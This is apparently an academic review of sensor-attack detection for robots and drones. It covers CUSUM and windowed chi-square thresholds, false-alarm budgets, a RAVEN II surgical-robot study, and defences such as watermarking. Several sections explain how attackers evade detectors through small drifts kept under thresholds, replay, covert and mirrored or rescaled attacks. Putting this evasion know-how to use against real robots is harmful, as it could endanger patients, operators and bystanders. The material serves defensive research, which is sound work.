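A small error that persists is more suspicious than one that appears once, but a single-step test doesn't distinguish between them. The windowed chi-square test instead adds up the last few values of *z* at each step. In *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017) calculated the test's thresholds for three sensors and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

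| Steps in the window | Threshold for the sum | Threshold per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.81 | 7.81 |
| 4 | 21.03 | 5.26 |
| 50 | 179.58 | 3.59 |

Without an attack, *z* averages 3. The threshold per step gets closer to 3 as the window grows, because random errors average out. If an attack raised the average to 4, the single-step test would raise an alarm on about 12% of steps instead of 5%, and the 50-step test would raise one on roughly 80% once the attack had lasted all 50 steps.

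At 20 readings a second, a 50-step window takes 2.5 seconds to fill. A single large gust stays in the window for 50 steps and can cause up to 50 alarms in a row, so anyone counting false alarms has to decide whether to count these as one alarm or 50.

CUSUM, the running total that Quinonez and colleagues used on their drone, subtracts an allowance *b* at each step:

*S*(*k*+1) = max(0, *S*(*k*) + |*r*(*k*)| − *b*)

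When the total exceeds the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and resets the total to zero. The table covers ten position readings from the warehouse vehicle, with a threshold of 10 cm. An attack begins at the seventh reading and raises the average residual from about 4 cm to 8 cm.

| Reading | Residual (cm) | Total, *b* = 2 | Total, *b* = 5 | Total, *b* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
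| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 11, false alarm | 0 | 0 |
| 7 (attack) | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 (attack) | 7 | 11, alarm | 5 | 1 |
| 9 (attack) | 9 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 (attack) | 8 | 13, alarm | 12, alarm | 4 |

None of these residuals would exceed a single-step limit of 10 cm. With an allowance of 5 cm, CUSUM detects the attack on the fourth reading of the attack, after 0.4 seconds. An allowance of 2 cm is smaller than the normal residual, so the total grows until it triggers a false alarm before the attack begins. With an allowance of 7 cm, the total grows by only about 1 cm per reading during the attack, so the alarm would take around ten readings.

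The delay is roughly the threshold divided by how much the average residual under attack exceeds *b*. Doubling the threshold to 20 cm with *b* = 5 would therefore delay the alarm to about the seventh attacked reading, but it would also make a short run of large residuals not caused by an attack less likely to trigger the alarm.

*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) shows how to choose *b* and the threshold for a CUSUM that adds up *z* instead of |*r*|. The paper proves that the total stays bounded without an attack if *b* is larger than the average of *z*, which equals the number of sensors. If *b* is too small, the total eventually reaches any threshold, even without an attack. Setting *b* just above the number of sensors gives the most sensitive test but leaves the least room for error, because the total starts to climb if the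 noise is slightly stronger than the engineers assumed.

No exact formula gives the threshold, so Murguia and Ruths approximate it. They divide the range from zero to the threshold into narrow bands and use the chi-squared distribution to find the probability of moving from each band to every other in one step. From these probabilities they calculate the average number of steps before a false alarm, called the average run length. The false-alarm rate per step is the inverse of this number, and they adjust the threshold until the rate is the one they want. The calculation assumes that successive values of *z* are independent, but a steady crosswind pushes many residuals the same way, so the threshold still needs checking on the real robot.

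### Changing the threshold with the conditions

A single threshold works poorly if a robot's residuals vary with what it is doing. Suppose a drone hovers 90% of the time and manoeuvres for the rest, and its residuals are three times as large when it manoeuvres. A single-step threshold with an overall false-alarm rate of 1% would be 4.9 times the standard deviation in hover. The monitor would raise almost no false alarms in hover, but would raise them in about 10% of its decisions during manoeuvres. Separate thresholds of 2.6 and 7.7 times the hover standard deviation would give a 1% rate in both modes and detect much smaller attacks in hover. The monitor would need to identify the drone's mode reliably and allow for the moment it switches.

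Load can vary continuously, so Lesi and colleagues adjusted the threshold according to measured motor current. Their testbed controlled the speed of a small electric motor. A load on the shaft slowed the motor in a way the model didn't predict, which looked like an attack on the speed sensor. A loaded motor draws more current, so they set the threshold to *a* × current + *c*, with *a* and *c* chosen for the motor. The residual then stayed below the threshold under load but exceeded it when they falsified the speed reading by 10%.

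They also tried keeping the threshold fixed and changing the model to predict that each command would affect speed less as the current rose. This also prevented the false alarm and still exposed the attack. Correcting the model is generally better, because a higher threshold hides real attacks along with the effects of the load. Either way, the monitor depends on the current sensor, and an attacker who can falsify the sensor's reading can make the monitor more tolerant.

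Wind has no such convenient measurement on most drones, but the threshold can follow the recent noise. *Flight Dynamics to Sensing Modalities* (2025) describes a drone that senses edges beneath it from changes in the vertical force on its body. Its algorithm estimates the noise level from the samples around the one it is testing and moves the threshold to keep the probability of a false detection constant. If the threshold is four times the typical disturbance, it is 0.4 N when the air causes disturbances of 0.1 N and 2 N when gusts cause disturbances of 0.5 N. The method was not built to detect attacks, and an attack that lasts long enough would raise the noise estimate and therefore the threshold.

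A detector may also need adjusting because the relative harm of false alarms and delays varies. A car can wait for more evidence when it is 200 m from an obstacle, but may not have time at 50 m. In *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Akowuah and Kong therefore change the CUSUM allowance as the car drives. Their system uses the fastest change observed in each sensor's readings to calculate how soon the car could reach an unsafe state. It then looks up an allowance that should let the detector catch an attack before then.

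They tested the system on about 2.5 hours of recorded driving in one car, with simulated ten-second attacks. A neural network predicted the readings. The table gives the detection delay for four of the six attacks at three allowances.

| Attack on the readings | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount added | 0.30 s | 0.53 s | 1.40 s |
| Gradual change | 1.57 s | 2.09 s | 2.56 s |
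| Ten-second transmission delay | 2.21 s | 2.48 s | 2.76 s |
| Replay of old readings | 0.42 s | 2.24 s | 4.63 s |

False alarms were very frequent with no allowance and dropped sharply with one. At allowances between 0.2 and 0.8, the detector missed none of the attacks. Adapting the allowance helps most against the replay attack, whose detection delay varies elevenfold over this range. It does little against the transmission-delay attack, and the detector would not catch the gradual change within one second at any of these allowances. The deadline calculation also starts from the current sensor readings, so an attacker who makes a fast car appear slow could make the deadline seem further away. The detector would then choose a slower setting when a quick one was needed.

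Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas (2022), in *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees*, base the alarm on how close the robot is to danger. They use a barrier function *B*, which is negative while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the limit. For a drone whose roll angle *φ* must stay within ±0.3 radians (about 17 degrees), *B* = *φ*² − 0.3². The detector raises an alarm if *B* rises too quickly once the drone is near the limit. In their simulation, it starts checking the roll at about 15 degrees, and the permitted rate of increase then shrinks over time.

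Garg and colleagues prove that, if disturbances stay within a known bound, the method detects every attack that could force the drone past its limit, and does so before the drone crosses it. The method can still raise false alarms, and it does not flag attacks that cannot force the drone past the limit. It may therefore keep a drone from crashing, but it would not stop an attacker from diverting a delivery without crossing the limit. The proof covers attacks on motors but not sensors, and the only test used a simulated quadrotor with one compromised motor.

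### From a rate to a number of alarms

A detector that checks consecutive windows of 227 ms makes about 15,850 decisions an hour. If 1% of its decisions on normal motion are false alarms, it raises about 158 an hour, or one every 23 seconds. To raise only one an hour, it needs a false alarm rate of about 0.006%.

An alarm budget is the number of false alarms per hour or per task that users can accept. Surgeons and factory managers can discuss this number more easily than a probability, because they know how much each interruption disrupts their work. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, likewise recommend reporting the average time between false alarms. This measure also suits tests such as CUSUM, which may need several readings to reach a decision.

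Estimates of the average time between false alarms can be uncertain. For one threshold in a water-tank experiment, Urbina and colleagues estimated 170 minutes between false alarms from eight hours of operation without an attack, or about three alarms. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for three alarms in eight hours runs from one every 55 minutes to one every 13 hours. They also point out that real operating data are the best source for such figures and simulations the least reliable.

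Running several checks at once increases the number of false alarms, and an alarm from any one check interrupts the robot, so a limit on false alarms has to cover the whole monitor. In the drone-swarm paper, one check had a false-alarm rate of 3.4% per time slot, and the combined rate for its layer was 4.6%. An extra safeguard reduced the single check's rate to 0.11%, but the combined rate fell only to 1.2% because the other checks still raised false alarms.

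### When attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose one delivery mission in 10,000 is attacked, and a detector catches 99% of attacked missions and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal ones. Over 10,000 missions, it will raise about 100 false alarms and one genuine alarm. The probability that a given alarm is genuine is

*dp* / [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

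where *p* is the share of missions under attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Here it is about 1%. People who expect the detection rate to answer this question are committing the base-rate fallacy, and would put the probability at 99%.

Catching a larger share of attacks barely helps, because even catching every attack would leave 100 false alarms for each genuine one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make about half of the alarms genuine. An independent second check could do the same if it ruled out 99% of the false alarms and confirmed nearly all the genuine ones. Two checks that share a sensor or a model would remove fewer false alarms, because the same gust could trigger a false alarm in both.

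Nobody knows the value of *p* for most robots, and it can change suddenly if criminals find a new method. This makes it risky to ignore an alarm just because all the previous ones were false.

### What a run without false alarms proves

The 2018 drone monitor raised no false alarms in 20 missions with each vehicle. If the true false-alarm rate is *p* per mission, the probability of 20 missions without a false alarm is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. The test therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate of up to about one false alarm in seven missions.

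When no trial produces a false alarm, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 1% per mission takes 299 missions without a false alarm, and showing that it is below one per hour takes about three hours without one. Pooling all 11 combinations of vehicle and software from the 2018 tests gives 220 missions without a false alarm and an upper limit of about 1.4%, but this limit is valid only if every combination has the same rate. It also applies only to conditions like those in the test, so no number of calm-weather flights can show how a detector behaves in a storm.

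Published false alarm rates are hard to compare because researchers count different things. The camera check on the Yaskawa arm raised false alarms on 0.5% of video frames, which comes to 540 an hour. In the test with a 5 mm shift, a path check on the ABB arm raised 2 false alarms in 114 six-second cycles, or 1.8%, which comes to about 10 an hour. The camera check therefore raises about 50 times as many false alarms per hour, despite its lower percentage. Rates calculated only from attack runs, like those for the 2016 RAVEN II detector, cannot be converted to false alarms per hour.

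### Small attacks on the RAVEN II

In a September 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues asked how small a deviation a monitor can detect on the RAVEN II at an alarm rate that surgeons could accept. They took 1 mm at the instrument's tip as the largest clinically acceptable deviation. Their results show that a monitor can score well on a test set and still be far from usable as an alarm.

The data came from public recordings of a real RAVEN II, with extra encoders on its joints to measure their true positions. None of the recordings contained an attack, so Zhang and colleagues added attacks afterwards, at three injection points:

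- The desired pose, after the software receives the surgeon's command and before it calculates the joint positions.
- The motor torque, after the safety checks and before the signal reaches the motor.
- The reported joint position, on its way back to the controller.

They also varied how each deviation was spread over time. A step introduces the whole deviation at once and holds it, a ramp builds it up gradually across the window, and noise adds a new random error to every reading. An attacker can make a reported position jump in one reading, but the arm itself takes time to move. In the recordings, it took 9–26 ms to complete 90% of a commanded step, so a sudden false command appears in the position readings as a short ramp.

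The fast check is a recurrent neural network that scores 227 ms windows of reported joint positions and motor torques. Zhang and colleagues also trained it to predict the instrument's next movements in clean windows, so it would learn how the robot moves instead of memorising peculiarities of each session. When they removed the injected deviation or shuffled the labels, the network's performance fell to chance, which suggests it was responding to the deviation and not to some other trace of the editing.

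The detection floor is the smallest deviation the detector can tell from normal motion. They defined it as the size at which the AUC reaches 0.9, meaning that a randomly chosen attacked window scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one 90% of the time. The table gives the floors for falsified position readings.

| Pattern | Joint deviation | Deviation at the tip | Floor under a fixed alarm budget |
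|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.0190° | 0.142 mm | None |
| Ramp | 0.1740° | 1.300 mm | None |
| Noise | 0.0041° | 0.031 mm | None |

By the AUC criterion, the network can detect a step seven times smaller than the clinical tolerance, and can detect even smaller noise. But it had no usable threshold for any of the three patterns under any alarm budget that Zhang and colleagues could evaluate with their data.

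The two results are compatible because AUC measures how well scores rank attacked windows above clean ones, without setting a threshold. If the scores of clean and attacked windows follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations, an AUC of 0.9 puts their means 1.8 standard deviations apart. A threshold that allows one false alarm an hour must be 3.8 standard deviations above the clean mean, and only about 2% of attacked windows would exceed it. Even at 158 false alarms an hour, the detector would catch only about 30% of attacked windows. A step change is harder still to detect because it is abrupt in only one window.

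Real scores can be less favourable. If 1% of clean windows score higher than every attacked window, the AUC can still be 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch an attack causes at least 158 false alarms an hour. The study's claim to detect steps well below 1 mm therefore holds for ranking attacked windows above clean ones, but not for an alarm that a surgical team could use.

The results were also worse when the network monitored the stream of commands instead of the reported positions. The smallest step it could detect was 0.29 mm, and it could not detect ramps or noise at any size tested. A step stands out because a surgeon's hand cannot jump, but a slow drift resembles a change of posture and added noise resembles tremor. The position readings contain less tremor because the robot's control loop filters out much of it.

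### Which residual responds to which attack

Neural network scores don't show which part of the robot an attacker has altered, so Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler residuals. The torque-to-motion residual compares a joint's reported movement with the movement its motor torque should cause. The tracking error compares the desired joint position with the reported one, after correcting for the 6–9 ms the arm takes to respond. The table gives both residuals' floors at the tip, again at an AUC of 0.9.

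| Injection point | Torque-to-motion residual | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Desired pose | Not detected | 2.85 mm |
| Motor torque | Probably not detected | 0.53 mm |
| Reported position | 0.81 mm | 1.35 mm |

A false position is inconsistent with the expected relation between torque and motion, because the motor did not cause the reported movement. As on an industrial arm, a false torque remains consistent with that relation if the monitor records the torque that reaches the motor. However, the false torque drives the arm away from its desired position, which increases the tracking error.

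A false desired pose is the hardest attack to detect. The controller moves the arm to the false pose with ordinary torques, which leaves only a brief tracking error while the arm catches up. A controller that follows its commands more closely shortens that error. Neither residual detects this attack within the 1 mm tolerance.

The floors for the two command-path attacks also depend on a simulation, because the recordings cannot show how the arm would have moved under a false command. For torque attacks, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the controller would not correct the error. In the 2016 experiments on the same type of robot, the controller did correct brief torque injections, so 0.53 mm may be optimistic.

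### Drift over hours

The ramp floor also sets the slowest attack that the fast check can detect. A deviation has to reach 0.174 degrees within 227 ms, a rate of 0.77 degrees per second. An attack at half that speed would go undetected in every window and still move the joint 23 degrees in a minute.

The robot's cables stretch far more slowly. Over six hours with a 500 g load, the reported position of the first joint drifted 0.8 degrees from its true position without any attack. That is about 0.000008 degrees per window, roughly 10,000 times smaller than the normal variation. A threshold low enough to detect it would keep the alarm on permanently, so only a comparison over hours can reveal the drift.

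But a comparison over hours also has to distinguish an attacker's drift from the cable's. Zhang and colleagues found two other motors that share a cable path, and the difference between their reported positions changes as the cable stretches. They fitted a straight line:

*e*₁ = *a d* + *b*

Here *e*₁ is the first joint's true position, measured by an external encoder, minus its reported position, and *d* is the difference between the other two motors. Natural stretching changes *e*₁ and *d* together. An attacker who alters only the first joint's reported position changes *e*₁ alone, which moves the point off the line. The slow check tests for this once an hour and detected deviations of 0.65 mm or more.

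The relation seems to have a physical cause, because it largely held when the researchers applied the line from the loaded session to one without a load. The slope *a* differed by only 6%, but the offset *b* moved by 0.121 degrees. If a degree at this joint moves the tip as far as in the step tests, that shift corresponds to about 0.9 mm at the tip, more than the deviation the check is meant to detect. The check might therefore need a new calibration after a change of load.

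There is little evidence for the slow check. Zhang and colleagues validated it on one joint, which they measured once an hour. They fitted the line's two coefficients to three points and tested the line on the next three. The check also requires an external encoder and may take an hour to detect an attack.

An attacker who knows about the relation can evade the check by also altering the other motors' readings so that *d* changes by 1/*a* times the change in *e*₁. In the researchers' tests, this kept the residual at its normal value of 0.145 degrees for false deviations of up to 0.8 degrees. The attacker only needs to know *a* to within about 10%, and can estimate it from the public recordings.

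## Attacks that stay within the detector's tolerance

A detector has to tolerate some deviation from the motion it predicts because of gusts, sensor noise and modelling errors. Quinonez and colleagues point out that a robot would not need sensors at all if engineers could predict its motion exactly from its commands. An attacker can avoid detection by keeping the errors they introduce within this tolerance, and an error that does no harm in one second can become dangerous if it lasts a minute.

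### How half a metre becomes thirty

Suppose a drone hovers over a fixed point and gets its position from GPS. Ten times a second, a simplified Kalman filter compares the GPS reading with its predicted position and corrects its estimate by 10% of the difference, called the residual. An attacker falsifies the GPS signal so that each reading is 0.5 m east of the prediction, just inside the detector's threshold.

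At each step the estimate moves 0.05 m east, and the controller flies the drone 0.05 m west to bring the estimate back to the hover point. The drone therefore drifts west at

0.1 × 0.5 m × 10 per second = 0.5 m/s

After a minute it is 30 m from where it should be, and the residual has never exceeded 0.5 m.

The example assumes that the controller responds at once and that nothing else measures horizontal position or speed. An accelerometer would detect the start of the drift but not the steady movement afterwards, which involves no acceleration. Correcting the estimate by only 5% of each residual would halve the drift, but the filter would then take about twice as long to correct genuine errors.

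### Measuring the worst undetected deviation

This attack never raises an alarm, so a detection rate cannot describe it. Urbina and colleagues proposed instead plotting the greatest physical deviation an attacker can cause without being detected against the average time between false alarms. Each detector threshold gives one point on the curve.

Suppose that the hovering drone's residuals are independent and normally distributed when there is no attack, with a standard deviation of 0.15 m. The detector tests one residual at a time, and the attacker keeps each one just below the threshold.

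| Threshold | False alarms | Undetected drift in one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 1,640 an hour | 18 m |
| 0.45 m | 97 an hour | 27 m |
| 0.60 m | One every 26 minutes | 36 m |
| 0.75 m | One every 48 hours | 45 m |

No threshold in the table makes this detector useful, because the attacker can move the drone 18 m even at the setting that produces 1,640 false alarms an hour. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.2 m and a threshold of 2 m would limit the drift to about 12 m with almost no false alarms, because the attacker could not keep the average residual above the allowance for long without raising an alarm. A comparison of detection rates on large, sudden attacks might not show this difference at all.

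Quinonez and colleagues applied the measure to their nonlinear drone detector and to their own version of the 2018 linear one. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about each detector and sent the largest false readings that would not raise an alarm. When the attacker falsified the roll gyroscope or GPS position, the drone ended up further from its target with the linear detector than with the nonlinear one. When the attacker falsified the altitude for 20 seconds, the drone crashed with the linear detector, but with the nonlinear detector its altitude changed slowly and it returned to the right height after the attack ended.

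For the pitch gyroscope, the researchers plotted the greatest deviation after 35 seconds against the expected time between false alarms. The nonlinear detector allowed much smaller deviations than the linear one. This is better evidence for the nonlinear detector than its 2% false-alarm rate on ordinary attacks, because the attacker in this test is trying to avoid an alarm. In another test, the nonlinear detector took less than 0.1 seconds to catch a gyroscope attack that the linear detector missed. But the researchers had designed that attack to evade the linear detector, so the result is weak evidence of how the nonlinear detector would perform against an attacker who had prepared for it.

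The paper does not state whether these flights were real or simulated. Each attack falsified only one quantity and maximised the false reading at each moment, which may not maximise the distance the drone travels, so the worst-case deviation could be larger. A longer attack can also cause a larger deviation, so the deviation measured after 35 seconds is not a limit for a whole mission.

*Out of Control* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2019) found that attacks could send drones and rovers well off course, or crash a drone, without triggering detectors based on control invariants or Kalman filters.

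### Attacks that leave nothing to detect

Lowering the threshold limits attacks that stay within the noise, but not attacks that leave every available reading exactly as it would be in normal operation. A passive detector, which only observes, cannot detect this second type at any false-alarm rate. Control theorists have studied three main kinds of these undetectable attacks, which require the attacker to have different knowledge and access.

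| Attack | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | A recording of suitable normal operation | All the readings the detector uses, and some way to cause harm |
| Zero-dynamics | An accurate model of the robot | Some of the motor commands, but no sensors |
| Coordinated falsification | An accurate model or, for some robots, only a symmetry and the starting position | Both commands and readings |

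Mo and Sinopoli analysed the first kind, replay, in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009). The attacker doesn't need the machine's equations, because the recording already obeys the physics. But the recording must match what the machine should be doing at the time, so replay works best on a machine that is holding still or repeating a cycle. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, add that the first replayed value must follow plausibly from the last true one. If the attacker replays only some sensors, live readings from the others may contradict the recording.

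A zero-dynamics attack alters only the motor commands. Ueda and Blevins (2024), in *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks on Remote Manipulator*, give the condition for it to be perfectly undetectable:

*y*(*x*₀, *u*, *a*) = *y*(*x*₀, *u*, 0) at all times

Here *x*₀ is the starting state, *u* the intended command, *a* the attacker's addition and *y* the readings. The two sides can be equal only if the robot's structure prevents some pattern of inputs from affecting the readings. For example, if two motors drive the same joint, an attacker can add 5 N·m to one and subtract 5 N·m from the other, and the joint will move normally while the gears wear out. An encoder on the joint would not detect this, but a current sensor on each motor would. Whether such an attack exists therefore depends on which sensors the designer installs.

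*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2013) uses a broader definition: an attack is undetectable if the readings during it could also have come from normal operation, even from a different starting state.

In coordinated falsification, the attacker changes the robot's commands and uses a model of the robot to remove the effect from the sensor readings. Roy Smith described a general version, the covert attack, in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (2011). The correction is only as accurate as the model. If the attack moves a robot 10 m and the model is wrong by 5%, it leaves a discrepancy of 0.5 m that a detector could find.

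### Robots that follow a mirrored or rescaled path

Recent experiments show that some robots are vulnerable to a much simpler form of coordinated falsification that needs no detailed model. The attacker only has to apply one fixed transformation to the commands and the matching one to the readings.

Ueda and Blevins tested this on a six-joint FANUC industrial arm. Its remote controller sends each joint a speed *u*, and the joint angle *q* follows the equation *q̇* = *u*. If an attacker cuts every commanded speed to a quarter and multiplies every reported movement by four, a command of 8 degrees per second turns the joint at 2, but the readings the controller receives change at 8. Those readings still satisfy the equation.

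With several joints, the factors become matrices, *S*ᵤ for the commands and *S*ₓ for the readings. The attack is perfectly undetectable under three conditions:

- *S*ₓ*S*ᵤ is the identity matrix, so the second transformation undoes the first.
- The first false reading equals the arm's true starting position.
- The attacker adds no constant to the commands.

The attacker needs access to both channels and must know the starting position, but does not need to know the control law or the planned path. The altered path also has to stay within the arm's reach, or the robot will report a fault.

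Without an attack, the arm drew a smiley face with an average error of 1.7 mm. When the researchers reduced only the commands to a quarter of their original size, a detector correctly estimated the reduction and the controller compensated, so the arm still drew the face with an average error of 2.3 mm. When they altered commands and readings together, the arm drew a rescaled, mirrored or skewed face, but the controller still calculated an error of 1.7 mm.

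Engineers often install a local controller that cancels an arm's complicated dynamics, so that the remote controller only has to handle a simple equation. Ueda and Blevins warn that this also makes the arm easier to attack from the network.

More complicated motion leaves the attacker fewer options. Ueda and Kwon (2024), in *Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation*, studied a TurtleBot 3, a small robot with two driven wheels. Its position (*x*, *y*) and heading *θ* follow

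*ẋ* = *v* cos *θ*,  *ẏ* = *v* sin *θ*,  *θ̇* = *ω*

where *v* is its speed and *ω* its rate of turn. Reversing every turn produces a mirror image of the path that obeys the same equations. Halving the speed also works if the attacker doubles the reported distances. But halving the rate of turn does not, because the heading enters through a sine and a cosine, and no constant factor can correct for that.

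In the scaling test, the robot moved at 0.01 m/s instead of 0.02 m/s and traced a half-size path. In the mirror test, it turned right wherever it should have turned left. The controller calculated the same tracking errors as it did without an attack, but overhead video showed the wrong paths. Unless the attacker also altered the scans, a laser scanner on the robot could have exposed the attack too, because the walls would not have matched the false position.

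With the full dynamics of an arm, Kwon, Kawase and colleagues (2024), in *Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks on Encrypted Bilateral Teleoperation System*, found that only mirroring remained. They connected two identical arms, one in Atlanta that a person moved by hand and one in Tokyo that copied it and sent back positions and forces. Each arm had a joint that turned left and right (angle *θ*₁) and one that moved up and down (*θ*₂):

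(*ml*² cos² *θ*₂ + *J*)*θ̈*₁ − 2*ml*² cos *θ*₂ sin *θ*₂ *θ̇*₁*θ̇*₂ = *τ*₁

*ml*²*θ̈*₂ + *ml*² cos *θ*₂ sin *θ*₂ *θ̇*₁² + *mgl* cos *θ*₂ = *τ*₂

Here *m* is the mass of the handle, *l* its distance from the second joint, *J* the inertia of the first link, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ the torques. If *θ*₁ and *τ*₁ both change sign, so does every term in the first equation. The second equation does not change, because it contains only the square of *θ̇*₁. A left-right mirror image of a movement therefore obeys the same physics. Because gravity still pulls downwards, an up-down mirror image does so only if a local controller cancels gravity. A doubled movement does not obey the same physics, because the equations contain squares and cosines.

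The experiment showed that the arm in Tokyo could move the wrong way while its operation felt normal to the person in Atlanta. The researchers placed the attack inside their own control software instead of breaking into the connection. A real arm is never perfectly symmetrical, and friction that differs between left and right would leave a small residual, though it might not exceed the threshold.

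Encrypting the link did not prevent the attack. The researchers used a form of encryption that lets a computer multiply numbers without decrypting them, so the controller never has to reveal its data. The same property lets an outsider without the key multiply the encrypted numbers. With ordinary authenticated encryption, the receiver would reject an altered message, but the controller could not calculate with the encrypted values.

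### Tighter models, and what learned models leave out

More accurate models reduce the harm an attacker can do without being detected. If a better model halved the hovering drone's normal residuals, the detector could halve its threshold at the same false-alarm rate, and the drift would also fall by half. But more accurate models require more measurement and maintenance. For example, the nonlinear drone model needed a wind sensor in gusts.

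Better models can also rule out some coordinated attacks, as the two-joint arm's full equations rule out rescaling. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* lists four further relations for walking robots. The forces on the feet must match the body's mass and acceleration, the legs must lift and land in a feasible order, the mechanical energy must match the work of the motors, and the legs must keep in step with one another. Falsifying one leg's data would break the last relation, but falsifying all the legs' data consistently might not, because a robot with matching left and right sides has a mirror symmetry.

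Some detectors learn normal behavior from recorded data, so engineers don't have to write equations. Erba and Tippenhauer tested whether four such detectors for industrial plants had learned any physics. They used recordings from a water-treatment testbed and simulated data from water systems. During attacks, they replaced the sensor readings with either a recording of normal operation or a constant, such as each sensor's average value. The constant was more revealing, because a tank's level cannot stay fixed while pumps fill and empty it. The table shows the share of attacked samples that each detector flagged.

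| Detector | Original attacks | With replayed readings | With constant readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns in one sensor's readings | 63% | 7% | 6% |
| Rules learned from all sensors | 47% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Prediction of one sensor from its past | 28% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Classifier using three sensors at two times | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The first three detectors accepted readings that no working plant could produce, each for a different reason. The first checks how far recent readings are from the centre of the normal data, and a constant average is close to that centre. The second applies many of its rules only when something changes, so a plant that appears frozen breaks none of those. The third predicts each value from earlier ones, which is easy when the value never changes.

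The classifier did better because it compares three sensors with one another and with their values 100 time steps earlier. Erba and Tippenhauer confirmed this by retraining it with less information. Without the earlier values, it missed every attack concealed by reporting each sensor's median value. With only one sensor, it missed all the false readings they tried. It resisted attacks equally well when trained only on normal data, so its advantage came from the relations it could check rather than from having seen attacks. It could not detect a full replay, which preserves all those relations. When the replay covered only two of the three sensors, the classifier flagged 77% of the attacked samples.

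Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the detectors from their published descriptions, and could not reproduce the original results for the rule-based one on the testbed data. The four detectors are also several years old and monitor processes much slower than a robot, so the results do not show what a newer network has learned from a robot's motion. They do show that a good score on recorded attacks is not evidence that a detector has learned physics. Engineers can test whether a detector has learned physics by giving it data that break a known physical relation.

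### Secret signals in commands and readings

A replayed recording of sensor readings obeys the physics but cannot respond to anything new. Watermarking exploits this by adding a small random signal to the robot's commands. The monitor has a copy of the signal and checks whether the readings respond to it. Mo and Sinopoli proposed this defence against replay in a 2009 paper.

Suppose a watermark changes a drone's acceleration by +0.2 or −0.2 m/s² at random, ten times a second. Each push changes the speed by 0.02 m/s, which is too small to see on its own because the noise in the measured change is 0.05 m/s. But the monitor can multiply each measured change by the expected one and add up the results. In genuine readings, the total grows in proportion to the number of pushes *n*, while its noise grows only as √*n*. The total is therefore 0.4√*n* standard deviations above zero on average. After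 100 pushes, or 10 seconds, that is four standard deviations, whereas the total in a replay stays around zero.

Doubling the pushes would cut the delay to 2.5 seconds but make the drone shake more. Even a small watermark uses energy and reduces accuracy the whole time, whether or not anyone is attacking. That may be acceptable for a warehouse vehicle but not for a surgical instrument in contact with tissue.

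Watermarking does not detect the mirrored and rescaled paths. Because the attacker alters commands and readings by matching transformations, the false readings still show the expected response to the watermark. The TurtleBot's false readings satisfied its equations for every possible command, including a random one. Watermarking also fails if the attacker can find out the secret signal and add a matching response to the false readings.

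Ueda and Kwon propose that the robot apply a secret formula to its true position and send the result to the controller along with the ordinary readings. The controller applies the same formula to the position it receives. If the two results differ by more than noise can explain, someone has altered the data.

Some formulas cannot detect a mirrored path. For example, *x*² + *y*² equals 5 both at *x* = 1, *y* = 2 and at the mirrored position *x* = 1, *y* = −2. Adding the term *x*²*y* separates the two positions, because the totals become 7 and 3. Detecting a rescaled path requires a formula that mixes different powers. Doubling both coordinates multiplies *x*² + *y*² by exactly four, which an attacker could reverse. Ueda and Kwon's example formula combines second, third and fourth powers, and it exposed both the mirrored and the rescaled path in their tests.

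The defence fails if the attacker learns the formula. Ueda and Kwon found that the formula becomes easier to infer as the robot covers more of its workspace, so they recommend changing the coefficients before each run. The robot also needs an uncompromised processor and true position readings to calculate the number, so the method protects the network link but not the sensors.

### Pushing a drone to expose false sensors

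A robot can also expose false readings by deliberately moving in a way that they would not match. If a hovering drone flies 5 m east and back, replayed sensor readings from when it was hovering will not show the movement. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, calculate such manoeuvres for drones that combine readings from several sensors, more than one of which may be giving false readings.

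The method divides the sensors into a trusted group and a suspicious group. It assumes that noise stays within known limits, and it represents the possible values as a zonotope:

{*c* + *Hz*, with every entry of *z* between −1 and 1}

The vector *c* is the centre, and the columns of *H* describe how far the shape extends in different directions. A zonotope is an interval in one dimension and a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equal in length in two. Adding two zonotopes, or applying a linear model to one, gives another zonotope, so the calculations are fast.

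At each step, the drone performs the following calculations:

1. It uses the dynamics model to find all the states it could have reached.
2. It narrows this set with the trusted sensors.
3. It works out which readings each suspicious sensor could give in the remaining states. If the actual reading is outside that range, the sensor is under attack.
4. For each combination of sensors that might be false, it calculates which readings the attacker could send without setting off the ordinary detector.
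5. It chooses a small additional command that should move the possible true readings away from the possible false ones.

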